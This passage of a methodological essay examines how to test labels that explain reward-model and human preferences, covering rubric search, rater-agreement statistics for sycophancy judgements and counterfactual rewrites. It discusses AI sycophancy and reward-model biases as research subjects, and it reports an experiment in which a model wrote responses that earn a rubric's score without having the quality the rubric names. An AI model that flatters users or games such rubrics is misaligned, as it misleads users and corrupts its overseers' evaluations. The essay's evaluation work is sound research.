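However, the figure for HH-RLHF is below the average, at 30%. Movva and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise partly because some information, such as whether a response is correct for the prompt, isn't in the response itself. Embeddings probably don't encode correctness, so the researchers removed prompts with objectively right answers before they began. The method is therefore unlikely to return the label "prefers correct answers", even for annotators who care about little else. If correct answers in a dataset also tend to contain less hedging, the method will return a label about hedging instead.

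A bigger problem with using these scores to support the labels is that the AUC is calculated from the features' numerical values, not their descriptions. If someone shuffled all the descriptions, so that the list-formatting feature became "mentions sustainability", the AUC would still be 0.672. The AUC is evidence that the features carry information about preferences. Only the fidelity score and two further checks, against annotators' written explanations and outside researchers' ratings, connect the features to their descriptions.

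Another part of the study does base its predictions on the descriptions themselves. To compare datasets, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a dozen descriptions, had it mark 10,000 pairs from each dataset, and ran the regressions on its marks. The results therefore depend on what the descriptions mean, at least as GPT-5-mini interprets them. They also show that a label's effect can differ between datasets, since flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF.

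### Searching for a whole rubric

A language model can also propose explanations directly, without using features. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) showed a model individual comparisons and asked for principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". Their algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and asks a language model which output that principle favors in every comparison. It drops principles that don't help to recover the annotators' choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It then ranks the rest by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly, and the top principles form a short "constitution". Finally, the researchers tested whether a judge model that follows this constitution makes the same choices as the annotators.

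OpenAI's Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, or ARGO, uses the same kind of test but searches much harder. Sodhi and colleagues look for the rubric, or grading guide, that minimises

average over comparisons of KL(reward model's preference ‖ judge's preference given the rubric)

Both preferences are probabilities that one response beats the other, and KL again measures how far they differ. Suppose the reward model gives the first response a 73% chance of winning. The penalty is 0.04 if a rubric leads the judge to estimate 60%, and 0.39 if it leads the judge to estimate 30%.

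The search repeats four steps. A language model writes candidate rubrics. A judge applies each one to a training set, which yields a single agreement score per rubric. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics, and its next prompt includes feedback on past attempts. For general users, the search reached the 76% accuracy mentioned earlier, compared with 64% for rubrics fitted to raw votes. That still leaves about one comparison in four unexplained, and the rubric could be missing an incentive that matters mainly in those comparisons.

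Sodhi and colleagues also fitted rubrics to a reward model trained on votes from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The general users' rubric allows minor inaccuracies, while the experts' rubric requires exactly what the user requested and penalises menus of extra options. Sodhi and colleagues say that the rubrics reflect both the groups' tastes and the different prompts and responses each group saw.

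Early in the search, the experts' rubric contained strict caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for a response with an invented citation. Later versions dropped most of these rules, and accuracy rose. The reward model stayed the same, so a change in how it scored invented citations can't explain why the rules were dropped. Sodhi and colleagues say they were dropped because they were easy to misapply. A rubric's content therefore depends partly on which rules the judge can apply correctly.

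The judge also affects the score through preferences from its own training, which often match the annotators'. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about equally well with and without a constitution. High agreement there is therefore almost no evidence that the constitution is right. They then reversed all the annotators' choices, so that the judge's usual preferences worked against it, and generated new constitutions. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one, so the constitution's words must have made the difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a poor score may be due to the judge.

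ARGO's 76% would be much easier to interpret next to the score of the same judge with no rubric.

### Two labels with the same predictions

The sustainability result from Community Alignment shows that a feature can predict well and be described accurately without revealing why annotators prefer some responses to others. The win rate was 34 points lower, or about one win in three, which could mean that annotators dislike environmentalism or that they dislike irrelevant material.

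Movva and colleagues favour irrelevance as the explanation because of examples they found in the pairs. In one, someone asks for stylish outfit ideas for a formal event, and the rejected response urges them to rent or buy second-hand because sustainability should come first. In another, a beginner asks how to build a website and gets advice about choosing a host that runs on renewable energy. The dataset contains many answers like these because its creators asked a single model for four responses with "diverse values" to each prompt, so sustainability comes up whether or not it is relevant to the question.

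The other features in the dataset support that reading. Win rates were 36 points higher for direct, practical answers that didn't turn the question into an ethical or systemic critique, and 19 points higher for responses that didn't emphasise technology. They were 25 points lower for cultural or spiritual reflections and 10 points lower for responses that focused on luxury. A dislike of unrequested angles could explain all four differences, whereas hostility to environmentalism wouldn't explain any of them.

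Politics may still play some part, because the size of the sustainability effect varied significantly with the annotators' political views, as well as with their country. When the researchers let the effect differ between individuals, they estimated an average coefficient of −0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the individual coefficients follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about one annotator in ten favours the sustainable answer. So irrelevance is the better label for the overall effect, but it may not fully explain every annotator's preferences.

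The win rate alone could not have distinguished these labels. Suppose one response in each of 1,000 pairs mentions sustainability, off topic in 950 pairs and on topic in 50. Suppose also that annotators care only about relevance, so this response wins 33% of the off-topic pairs and 50% of the on-topic pairs. The label "dislikes sustainability" predicts that the other response wins every pair, which is correct about 66% of the time. The label "dislikes irrelevant material" predicts the same result for the 950 off-topic pairs but makes no prediction for the other 50. With random guesses for those 50, it is also correct about 66% of the time.

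The two labels make different predictions only on the 50 on-topic pairs, where the first predicts a win rate of 33% and the second predicts 50%. With 50 pairs, the standard error is about 7 points, which is barely small enough to distinguish them. A sample of 200 on-topic pairs would be comfortable, but adding off-topic pairs would not help. Anyone who doubts the label should therefore collect more questions on which the predictions differ, such as how to cut a household's emissions, or edit sustainability into and out of otherwise identical responses.

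Which label is right also depends on whose preference it describes. Movva and colleagues caution that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the annotators' choices, so a reward model trained on Community Alignment could learn to penalise every mention of sustainability, including in answers about household emissions. "Dislikes sustainability" would then accurately describe the reward model but not the annotators.

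Two tools that describe the same data will produce some correlated labels. Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest descriptions from their own method and ten from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Tested separately, 43 of their 50 descriptions and 28 of the other 50 were significant predictors. When the researchers put both sets into one regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. On Community Alignment, Inverse Constitutional AI went from five significant descriptions to one. The four that lost significance aren't necessarily wrong, because a regression attributes a shared difference to whichever description measures it more precisely. A description that names the true reason but measures it imprecisely can therefore lose significance when another description precisely measures something correlated with that reason.

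Changing the embedding model can have a similar effect. Movva and colleagues reran their method on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and matched each feature to its nearest counterpart. They judged the matched features to be very similar, and most are. But one feature described as withholding instructions for a "harmful or rude action" was matched to one described as responding briefly without specific detail. Refusals are often brief and vague, so both descriptions could predict the same votes. Which description a developer read would determine whether they thought about safety or length.

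Sometimes a label adds a judgement that the prediction didn't test. Findeis and colleagues found that the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena. The judge treated this principle as relevant to 97% of comparisons. Those can hardly all contain an overly long response, so the judge was presumably picking the longer one. Another principle, to select the response that "contains redundant information", matched only 39.7%. Annotators therefore leaned towards longer responses but away from redundant ones, which is evidence against describing the responses they preferred as "overly" long.

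Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different constitutions may fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. They warn in particular about explanations of what demographic groups prefer, because someone could choose whichever well-fitting constitution suits their prejudice.

### Which line of the rubric did the work?

Rubrics add another difficulty because their parts are tested together. The general users' rubric from ARGO has eight categories, including one that rewards "variety and creativity". If the other seven predict the reward well, that category could add nothing to the prediction, or even make it slightly worse, and still appear in a top-scoring rubric.

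*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics from six methods by measuring how well judges given each rubric predicted human preferences. The rubrics differed greatly, with one method averaging about three criteria and another about 26, but average accuracy ranged only from 65.0% to 68.7%. The most accurate method used 20 criteria so specific that, on the dataset where Roy and colleagues checked, fewer than one applied to a typical prompt. Another method wrote four criteria from a description of the task, without looking at any preferences, and reached 68.2%. Since those four criteria weren't derived from the annotators' choices, the judges were probably good at guessing preferences anyway. With the smallest judge, Roy and colleagues' own best-predicting rubric did worse than no rubric.

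Some tools nevertheless accept rubrics on even weaker evidence. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a method that writes a rubric for a pair of responses and keeps it if a judge using it picks the response that the annotator preferred. A rubric that made the judge choose at random would be kept half the time. This test may be fine for producing training data in bulk, which is the method's purpose, but passing it is very weak evidence for any particular line of the rubric.

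Researchers also can't assume that a judge responds only to a rubric's words. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels but kept their definitions the same. Even after conversion back to the original scale, judges' ratings had shifted by more than their usual run-to-run variation.

Testing criteria one at a time catches some of these problems. Roy and colleagues first chose criteria partly by how often they distinguished the two responses in a pair. Paired responses very often differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time, in which case length does little to predict their preference. The researchers then checked whether the preferred response scored higher on each criterion and dropped the criteria that failed. Average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%.

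*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide the credit exactly for one kind of rubric, a checklist in which an answer must pass every item. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's result among its members. If three checks fail a flawed answer, each gets a third of the credit, and if only one does, it gets all the credit. The same rule assigns blame when checks fail a good answer.

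Some checks in a checklist can affect the results much more than others. Asgari and colleagues tested checklists on answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source. Going from three generic checks to ten raised the share of unfaithful answers caught from 92.5% to 95.0%, but cut the share of faithful answers that passed from 77.5% to 41.2%. A single check for conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports failed more than half of the faithful answers to questions.

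These checklists grade answers and don't describe a reward, and ARGO's later rubrics don't specify how the judge should combine the lines, so the simple arithmetic no longer applies. The nearest substitute is to delete a line, run the judge again and measure how far its agreement with the reward model falls. If two lines overlap, deleting only one may change nothing because the other remains, so researchers would have to delete them together as well as separately.

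A rubric line that clearly affects the score may still not measure what its words describe. Roy and colleagues had one model write responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and a second model check whether they did. About 30% of these attempts succeeded against the method with the highest accuracy, 68.7%, and about 50% succeeded against another method with 68.2% accuracy. These rates are rough, because the checking model was right 73% of the time when it reported a violation. Still, two rubrics that predict ordinary preferences almost equally well can differ greatly in how easily a response earns the score without having the quality.

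## Do raters agree on when the label applies?

To test whether a feature raises the reward, researchers first need someone to decide which responses have it. If one person calls a reply sycophantic and another calls it polite, a correlation between "sycophancy" and reward depends on who rated the replies. Researchers therefore have several raters score the same responses and report how well the scores match. Several coefficients measure this agreement, and they may give very different impressions of the same ratings.

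### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. When a feature is rare, two raters will agree on most items by luck. Suppose two people read 100 replies and each marks six as sycophantic:

| Invented data | Second rater: sycophantic | Second rater: not |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: sycophantic | 1 | 5 |
| First rater: not | 5 | 89 |

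They agree on 90 of the 100 replies. But they flagged 11 replies between them, and agree on only one of those. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the raters would reach if each kept the same rate of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. Here it is (.06 × .06) + (.94 × .94) = .8872, so κ = (.9000 − .8872) / (1 − .8872) = .11. If each rater had marked half the replies as sycophantic and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be .50 and κ would be .80.

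Researchers often describe kappa using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which .41 to .60 is "moderate" and .61 to .80 is "substantial". *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that handle images, uses these bands but treats them as a convention. That seems wise, because a "substantial" kappa can depend on a single rating. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied spoken conversations in which nearly every transcript counted as sycophantic. On 19 test transcripts, their judge model and a human coder agreed 94.7% of the time, with a kappa of .64. Those figures are consistent with both raters labeling 17 transcripts sycophantic, both labeling one not sycophantic, and the two disagreeing on one. If the judge model had labeled the shared non-sycophantic transcript sycophantic, kappa would have dropped to zero or slightly below.

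Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha for the invented table is .12, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat ratings that are close together on a scale as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

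Kappa has a weighted version that also gives credit for near misses, and the choice of version can change how strong the agreement appears. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, compared a sycophancy judge with human scores on 50 responses. The judge matched the human score exactly 54% of the time and came within one point 84% of the time. Weighted kappa was .73 ("substantial" agreement), but when the researchers reduced the scores to pass or fail, ordinary kappa was .54 ("moderate").

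Raters may also agree on whether a reply is sycophantic without agreeing on how sycophantic it is. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, average kappa between pairs of raters was .58 for the yes-or-no verdict and .21 for scores from 1 to 5. An earlier version had reported .71 and concluded that the construct was well defined. The raters were not independent of the author, so even the lower figures may overstate agreement. But an unweighted kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, which could explain some of the drop. Because a reward label describes a difference between more and less of a feature, agreement on which of two responses to the same prompt is more sycophantic would probably be a more useful measure.

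### What 106 experts agree on

For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. One common version is

variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

If every rater gives each item the same score, all the variance lies between items and the result is 1.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 researchers to rate 24 short descriptions of AI behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% of the researchers agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, their ratings of the behaviours had a single-rater reliability of only .184 (95% CI .117 to .312). This means that differences between the behaviours accounted for about 18% of the variance in individual ratings. When ratings were averaged across all 106 researchers,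 the reliability was .960.

Both figures describe the same data. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = (106 × .184) / (1 + 105 × .184) = 19.5 / 20.3 = .96

Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a large enough panel produces a stable average even when its members disagree a lot. The .960 means that another 106 similar experts would probably put the 24 behaviours in nearly the same order. It doesn't show that experts agree with each other, but a researcher can use the averages as a record of how the field as a whole applies the word. For a team that relies on one expert, the relevant figure is .184, which means that a different expert could easily have given different answers.

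The gap between the two numbers provides no evidence beyond the low number itself, because the formula produces such a gap for any panel this large. Ye and colleagues, however, treat the gap as evidence that the construct is fragmented.

The low figure is also partly due to how the researchers prepared the data. Nine of the 24 items describe the opposite of sycophancy, such as correcting a user's error, and the researchers flipped the ratings of those items before the analysis. Experts rated error correction −1.10 on average, which became +1.10, a score similar to those of the sycophantic behaviours. Flipping the ratings removed much of the contrast between sycophancy and its opposite. Without the flip, the published means and standard deviations give a single-rater reliability of about .33, which is still low but is a fairer estimate of how well one expert separates sycophantic behaviour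 from its opposite. Five participants also said afterwards that they were unsure about the negative end of the scale, so not all of the disagreement is about sycophancy.

The experts rated descriptions, not actual responses. Two of them could agree on which replies contain unwarranted praise and still disagree on whether that counts as "sycophancy". Reading the replies more carefully would not settle that disagreement, but a narrower label, such as "unwarranted praise", might.

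### How noisy ratings hide a real incentive

Unreliable ratings also weaken the correlations that researchers use to test a label. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its reliability in this sense is close to 1. Suppose a reward depends only on deference, and a single rater's deference scores have a reliability of .184. The true correlation between deference and the reward is 1, but the expected correlation between the ratings and the reward is √.184, or about .43. A true correlation of .50 would appear as about .21, and a team might well discard the label because the correlation looked too weak.

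Averaging several raters raises this ceiling, as the two formulas show:

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .18 | .43 |
| 3 | .40 | .64 |
| 5 | .53 | .73 |
| 11 | .71 | .84 |
| 106 | .96 | .98 |

The table's starting value comes from a survey about descriptions, and ratings of actual responses could be more or less reliable. The ceilings would also be slightly higher if the same people rated every item, because a constant tendency to rate high does not affect a correlation. Even so, three annotators per response is common but may be too few for a label as contested as sycophancy.

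Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the reliability, but any uncertainty about the reliability makes the estimate uncertain too. With the survey's confidence interval, an observed .21 could correspond to a true correlation from .38 to .61. Method variance can also raise a correlation above the ceiling, for instance when the same judge produces both sets of ratings.

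### Do judge models agree with people?

Most recent studies of sycophancy use a judge model for most of the rating and check it against human raters on a sample. The judge often agrees with the human raters more closely than they agree with each other. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched the majority vote of three annotators on 81.5% of 300 responses (κ = .63), while the annotators matched one another 75.2% of the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found 79.0% agreement between model and human raters and 72.9% between human raters. In *The Granularity Gap*, the judge reached a kappa of .78 against the consolidated human ratings, compared with .58 between individual raters on the same yes-or-no verdict.

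This doesn't necessarily make the judge a better rater than a person, because a majority vote contains less noise than any single vote and is therefore easier to agree with. Suppose the three GPT-4o annotators were equally likely to be right and their errors were independent. Each would have to be right about 85.5% of the time for pairs of them to agree 75.2% of the time, and their majority would then be right about 94.3% of the time. A judge that was also right 85.5% of the time would match that majority on about 81.4% of responses, which is almost exactly what the study found. The judge therefore looks about as accurate as one annotator. All the annotators were authors of the paper, so they may have shared an understanding of the label that outsiders lack.

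Agreement also varies widely between labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judge models on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa between the judges' majority vote and the human consensus ranged from .34 for "Embellishes" to .97 for "No Referral". "No Referral" is presumably much easier to check, since a reply either refers the user to help or doesn't. An average kappa across labels can be high even when raters apply one of them inconsistently.

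### Agreement without validity

Raters can agree almost perfectly and all be wrong. If the instructions define sycophancy as agreeing with the user, raters will find the definition easy to apply, and their kappa might be .95. But they will also label as sycophantic every reply that agrees with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' stricter definition, *inappropriate* agreement, avoids this error, but it requires raters to know whether each user was right, so kappa would probably fall. A team that revises its instructions until agreement is high may therefore measure something simpler than the label describes.

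Judge models can share mistakes too, because developers train them on much of the same text and often on each other's outputs. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, used two judge models, and its authors reviewed the results. In a random sample of 100 cases on which the judges agreed, the authors overturned ten, all of which both judges had passed as not sycophantic. The judges disagreed on another 530 cases, and the authors ruled 520 of those sycophantic. Both results suggest that the judges were too lenient in similar ways. The authors' rulings could also be wrong, but agreement between the judges clearly did not show that their labels were correct.

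The psychosis study contains similar evidence. Its three-judge majority vote reached an overall kappa of .74 against the human consensus, while the best single judge, Gemini, reached .75. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts an improvement from combining judges, but it assumes that their errors are unrelated. If they were, the kappa between two judges should be roughly the product of their kappas with the human consensus. For Gemini and Qwen that product is .75 × .68 = .51, but their measured kappa was .70, so they must often depart from the human consensus on the same items. Both judges might be right on some of those items, but a second judge with the same tendencies provides little independent confirmation.

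Frantzi and colleagues had Gemini rate conversations produced by GPT-4o, to reduce the risk that a judge would favour a model like itself. This is sensible, but models from two companies can still share misconceptions. Checking a sample of the cases where the judges agree is probably more informative, and it takes much less work than checking every case.

### Annotators' reasons and outside opinions

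Asking annotators why they chose a response seems a more direct way to check a label. Movva and colleagues could do this for part of the Community Alignment dataset, where annotators had explained their choices in writing. The researchers' method did not use these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features most active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

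The 27-point gap is good evidence that the features capture differences people notice. It is weaker evidence about what they prefer, because a comment could match a feature whether it praised or criticized it. For example, one annotator praised a restaurant suggestion for its locally sourced and sustainable ingredients. That comment would match the sustainability feature, even though annotators tended to reject responses with that feature.

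People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Movva and colleagues cite *Telling more than we can know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which describes a study where shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of its cause because they cannot observe the cause itself. An annotator who picked a response because it was longer might sincerely write that it gave "practical tips". A feature about practical advice would match this explanation, even though the annotator chose the response for its length.

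A mismatch between a label and the reasons annotators give is also hard to interpret. Confidence may sway annotators even if they never mention it, so the label "prefers confident answers" could still be correct. A better test would be to edit how confident the response sounds and see whether their choice changes.

Movva and colleagues also showed 47 predictive features to three machine-learning researchers from outside the project, a check they call a basic "sniff test". By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. "Interpretable" meant that the description was clear and that the rater could easily decide whether a response fitted it. But the raters judged the descriptions without having to apply them. Three people can all find "gives a neutral reply" clear and still disagree about which replies are neutral. To measure agreement,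 the researchers would have to ask all three to label the same responses and then calculate kappa for each feature.

### Who has to perceive the sycophancy?

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the models' behaviour as sycophantic, even though sycophancy means trying to win someone's approval. Only one study used crowdworkers for evaluation, and they rated overall performance. For studies that don't measure human perceptions of sycophancy, they recommend more modest terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

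The advice about names is sound, because a test that counts changed answers measures only how often answers change. It is less clear that human perception should decide whether a reply is sycophantic. Flattery works best when its target doesn't notice it, so the user may be the worst person to ask. An observer who isn't being flattered can judge better, but may not know whether the user's claim was true.

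In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) have since collected such observers' perceptions. In three samples totalling 877 people, participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The final questionnaire has eight items, and people gave clearly higher scores to chatbots that the researchers had instructed to flatter and agree than to ones instructed to challenge the user. Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was .86 in one sample and .83 in another. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, Cronbach's measures how closely people's answers to the eight items correlate, not whether two people give the same conversation the same score.

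Three language models that filled in the questionnaire separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply than people did. But the chatbots had opposite instructions, which made them much easier to tell apart than two ordinary responses in preference data. Rehani and colleagues left open whether the three models agree about individual conversations and whether a model would give the same ratings twice.

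## Does the reward change when only the labelled feature changes?

A reward can depend on something that tends to accompany the labelled feature, rather than on the feature itself, even when the label predicts the reward and raters agree on when it applies. The most direct way to check is to edit a response so that only the feature changes, then score both versions, called a counterfactual pair, with the reward model. If the label describes a real incentive, the version with the feature should usually score higher.

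### When a preference counts as a bias

Wang and colleagues calculate bias strength as the average difference in reward across such pairs, so changes of +0.9, +0.4 and −0.1 on three prompts give 0.4. Adding the correct answer would also raise the reward, so a positive bias strength doesn't by itself indicate a fault. The researchers therefore show each pair to a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and record the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the feature, counting each tie as half. They call the feature a bias if its bias strength is positive and that share is below half.

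Their search covered 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories. For each topic, language models proposed candidate features and revised the promising ones over several rounds. Some features found this way will have raised the reward by luck, so the researchers retested the final candidates on held-out prompts. For the retest, three models from different companies (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) each made their own edits. The researchers also multiplied each p-value by the number of candidates (the Bonferroni correction). With ten candidates, a result needs an uncorrected p-value below .005 to be significant at the .05 level.

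After they removed duplicates and features that didn't seem undesirable, 17 candidates from seven topics remained. They tested these on prompts that the search had not used. This time they calculated a p-value for each of the three rewriters and doubled the median, so a candidate needed support from at least two rewriters. Ten of the 17 were significant at the .01 level for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven had passed the previous stage, so a team that stopped there would have reported them too. The last test was stricter, so some of the seven may still be real.

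The choice of judge probably matters more than Wang and colleagues suggest. They expect it to be "not particularly important" if the judge is capable and aligned, but a preference that the judge shares with the reward model will never count as a bias. The judge models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues picked sycophantic replies far more often than people did, so a search that relied on one of them would probably have missed a bias towards sycophancy.

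Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, consider a simple model in which judges' scores depend on quality and on one shared nuisance, such as length. They prove that even with unlimited scores, you can't tell which of the two is quality. So they also test the judges with counterfactual pairs, by editing the format or length of responses and seeing which judges' scores move together. They then reduce the influence of that shared movement on the combined score. Across 12 datasets, this improved accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points on yes-or-no and preference tasks.

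### Adding the feature and taking it away

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why a reward model scores one response in a pair higher than the other. A language model sees which response scored higher and suggests features that might explain the difference, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity". Each feature must then pass two tests. The reward should rise when an editor adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, and fall when the editor removes it from the higher-scoring one.

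GPT-4o's candidate explanations passed both tests in 35% to 38% of cases across three reward models. He and colleagues then trained smaller models to write explanations, using the candidates that had passed as good examples and those that had failed as bad ones. The trained models' explanations passed both tests in 38% to 48% of cases. An older method, which picks from a fixed list of attributes such as clarity and correctness, passed both in 19% to 23%.

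The appendix defines success as any change in the expected direction, with no minimum size. In one successful example, which asks how many legs a MacBook has, adding a clarification to a response that said "four legs" raised the reward by 5.562, while removing one from the better response lowered it by only 0.328. The two results count equally, as would a change of 0.001. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a much stricter rule to test explanations of language models' behaviour. An edit to a prompt counts as having an effect if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, as having no effect if the change is at most 15 points, and as neither if the change is in between.

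### What would a wrong label score?

Since any change counts, the pass rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a meaningless edit would pass. A coin flip is probably the wrong baseline for this. If each test were a coin flip, a candidate would pass both 25% of the time, and GPT-4o's 35% to 38% would look clearly better.

A candidate reaches the editor only if a language model finds the feature clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or weaker in the other. The editor can also make no change. Candidates that are screened out or left unedited seem to count as failures, because GPT-4o's pass rates for two of the reward models correspond to whole numbers out of 900, the total number of candidates from 300 pairs. Counting them as failures would push the chance rate below 25%.

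The choice of responses has the opposite effect. Part of any score depends on incidental wording, and the higher-scoring response probably has wording that happened to raise its score. Almost any edit to it is therefore more likely to lower the reward than to raise it, and the opposite holds for the lower-scoring response. If meaningless edits moved the reward in the expected direction 65% of the time in each test, 42% of them would pass both, which is more than GPT-4o's candidates achieved. Length could have a similar effect. Adding a feature usually makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter, so if a reward model favours longer responses, many candidates might pass regardless of what they describe.

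A better baseline would use the same responses and the same editor to change about as much text, but edit features unrelated to the original difference in reward. He and colleagues nearly had this baseline. They made random edits to a sample of 50 pairs, but reported only the quality of the rewrites and not the effect on reward. Without such a baseline, we can use the pass rates to compare methods but not to estimate what share of the labels are right.

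Of the candidates that passed the adding test, 70% to 78% of GPT-4o's and 69% to 79% of the trained explainers' also passed the removing test. That share should have risen if training had taught the explainers to find causes more reliably. However, a judge model could pick out the higher-scoring response from the candidate's description alone more often, with the rate rising from 75–79% to 82–92%. The explainers may have mostly learned to describe features that really differ between the two responses. That is useful, but it is evidence that the feature is present, not that it causes the reward.

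### Why edits fail

Changing one feature of a text usually changes others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual text "intractable" to generate and uses language models to approximate it. An example from He and colleagues shows how rough these approximations can be. The prompt is "Why can cattle fly?", and the candidate feature is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response said both that cattle have wings or the ability to fly and that they can't naturally fly. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the front, and the reward rose from 0.297 to 3.031. The new response is more direct, but it also contains a clear correct answer that the old one lacked.

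The edit to remove directness from the same candidate isolates that feature better. It mostly moved the statement that cattle can't fly from the start of the response to the end, and the reward fell from 7.062 to 5.750. The effect of directness on the reward here may therefore be closer to 1.3 than to 2.7.

Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to preserve a response's approximate length, tone and mistakes, but that isn't always possible. In one pair, the user asks for confirmation that contrails are a cover story for chemtrails, and the original response is a five-word refusal. Adding a suggestion to speak with a mental health professional made it 18 words long. If the reward rises, the cause may be the suggestion or just that the refusal is less curt.

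A model can also react to an edit regardless of what the edit was meant to change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result on its own doesn't show gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. When they did this for an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect of the patient's gender or the writing style. The same method did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it isn't too strict to find an effect.

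This problem is more serious for a pass-or-fail rule than for an average reward difference. If paraphrasing raises the reward as often and as much as it lowers it, the changes cancel out in the average over enough pairs. Averaging doesn't help when rewriting consistently moves the reward in one direction, for example because the rewriter always fixes typos.

Wang and colleagues' results are vulnerable to this kind of error. Their definition compares two rewritten versions, but to save money they used the original response as the version without the feature, so only one response in each pair has been rewritten. They checked that most originals lacked the feature, although for one candidate feature, praising vigilance about conspiracies, a third of the originals already had it. They used three rewriters, which helps only if the rewriters tend to make different unintended changes. The judge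 also provides some protection, because if a rewriter improved the text in other ways, the judge would probably favour the rewrite too, and the feature would not count as a bias.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for the unintended changes a language model makes when rewriting a response by comparing two rewritten versions. If a response has the feature, the model removes it and then adds it back, and if the response lacks the feature, the model does the reverse. The researchers compare the scores of these two rewrites and discard the original's score.

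They tested the method on film reviews where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos to reviews that start with a vowel, then measured how starting with a vowel affects the reward. The true effect should be about zero, since the reward model has no obvious reason to care about the first letter. The scores for one review were:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
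|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives

−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

which looks like a large penalty for starting with a vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives

−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The rewriter had corrected the typos without being asked. The second comparison removes the effect of that correction because neither version has typos. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites moved further from zero, while those from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

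The correction can make a large difference for real labels. Reber and colleagues print the scores for eight randomly sampled answers to questions on Reddit, which GPT-4o had made longer or shorter. With single rewrites, the longer version scored higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average. With double rewrites, it scored higher in five, and the average difference was 0.002. One original, a comment about early shooting games, lacks capital letters at the start of its sentences, and GPT-4o added them while lengthening it. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect of length, but the full results follow the same pattern. Across several reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses would suggest.

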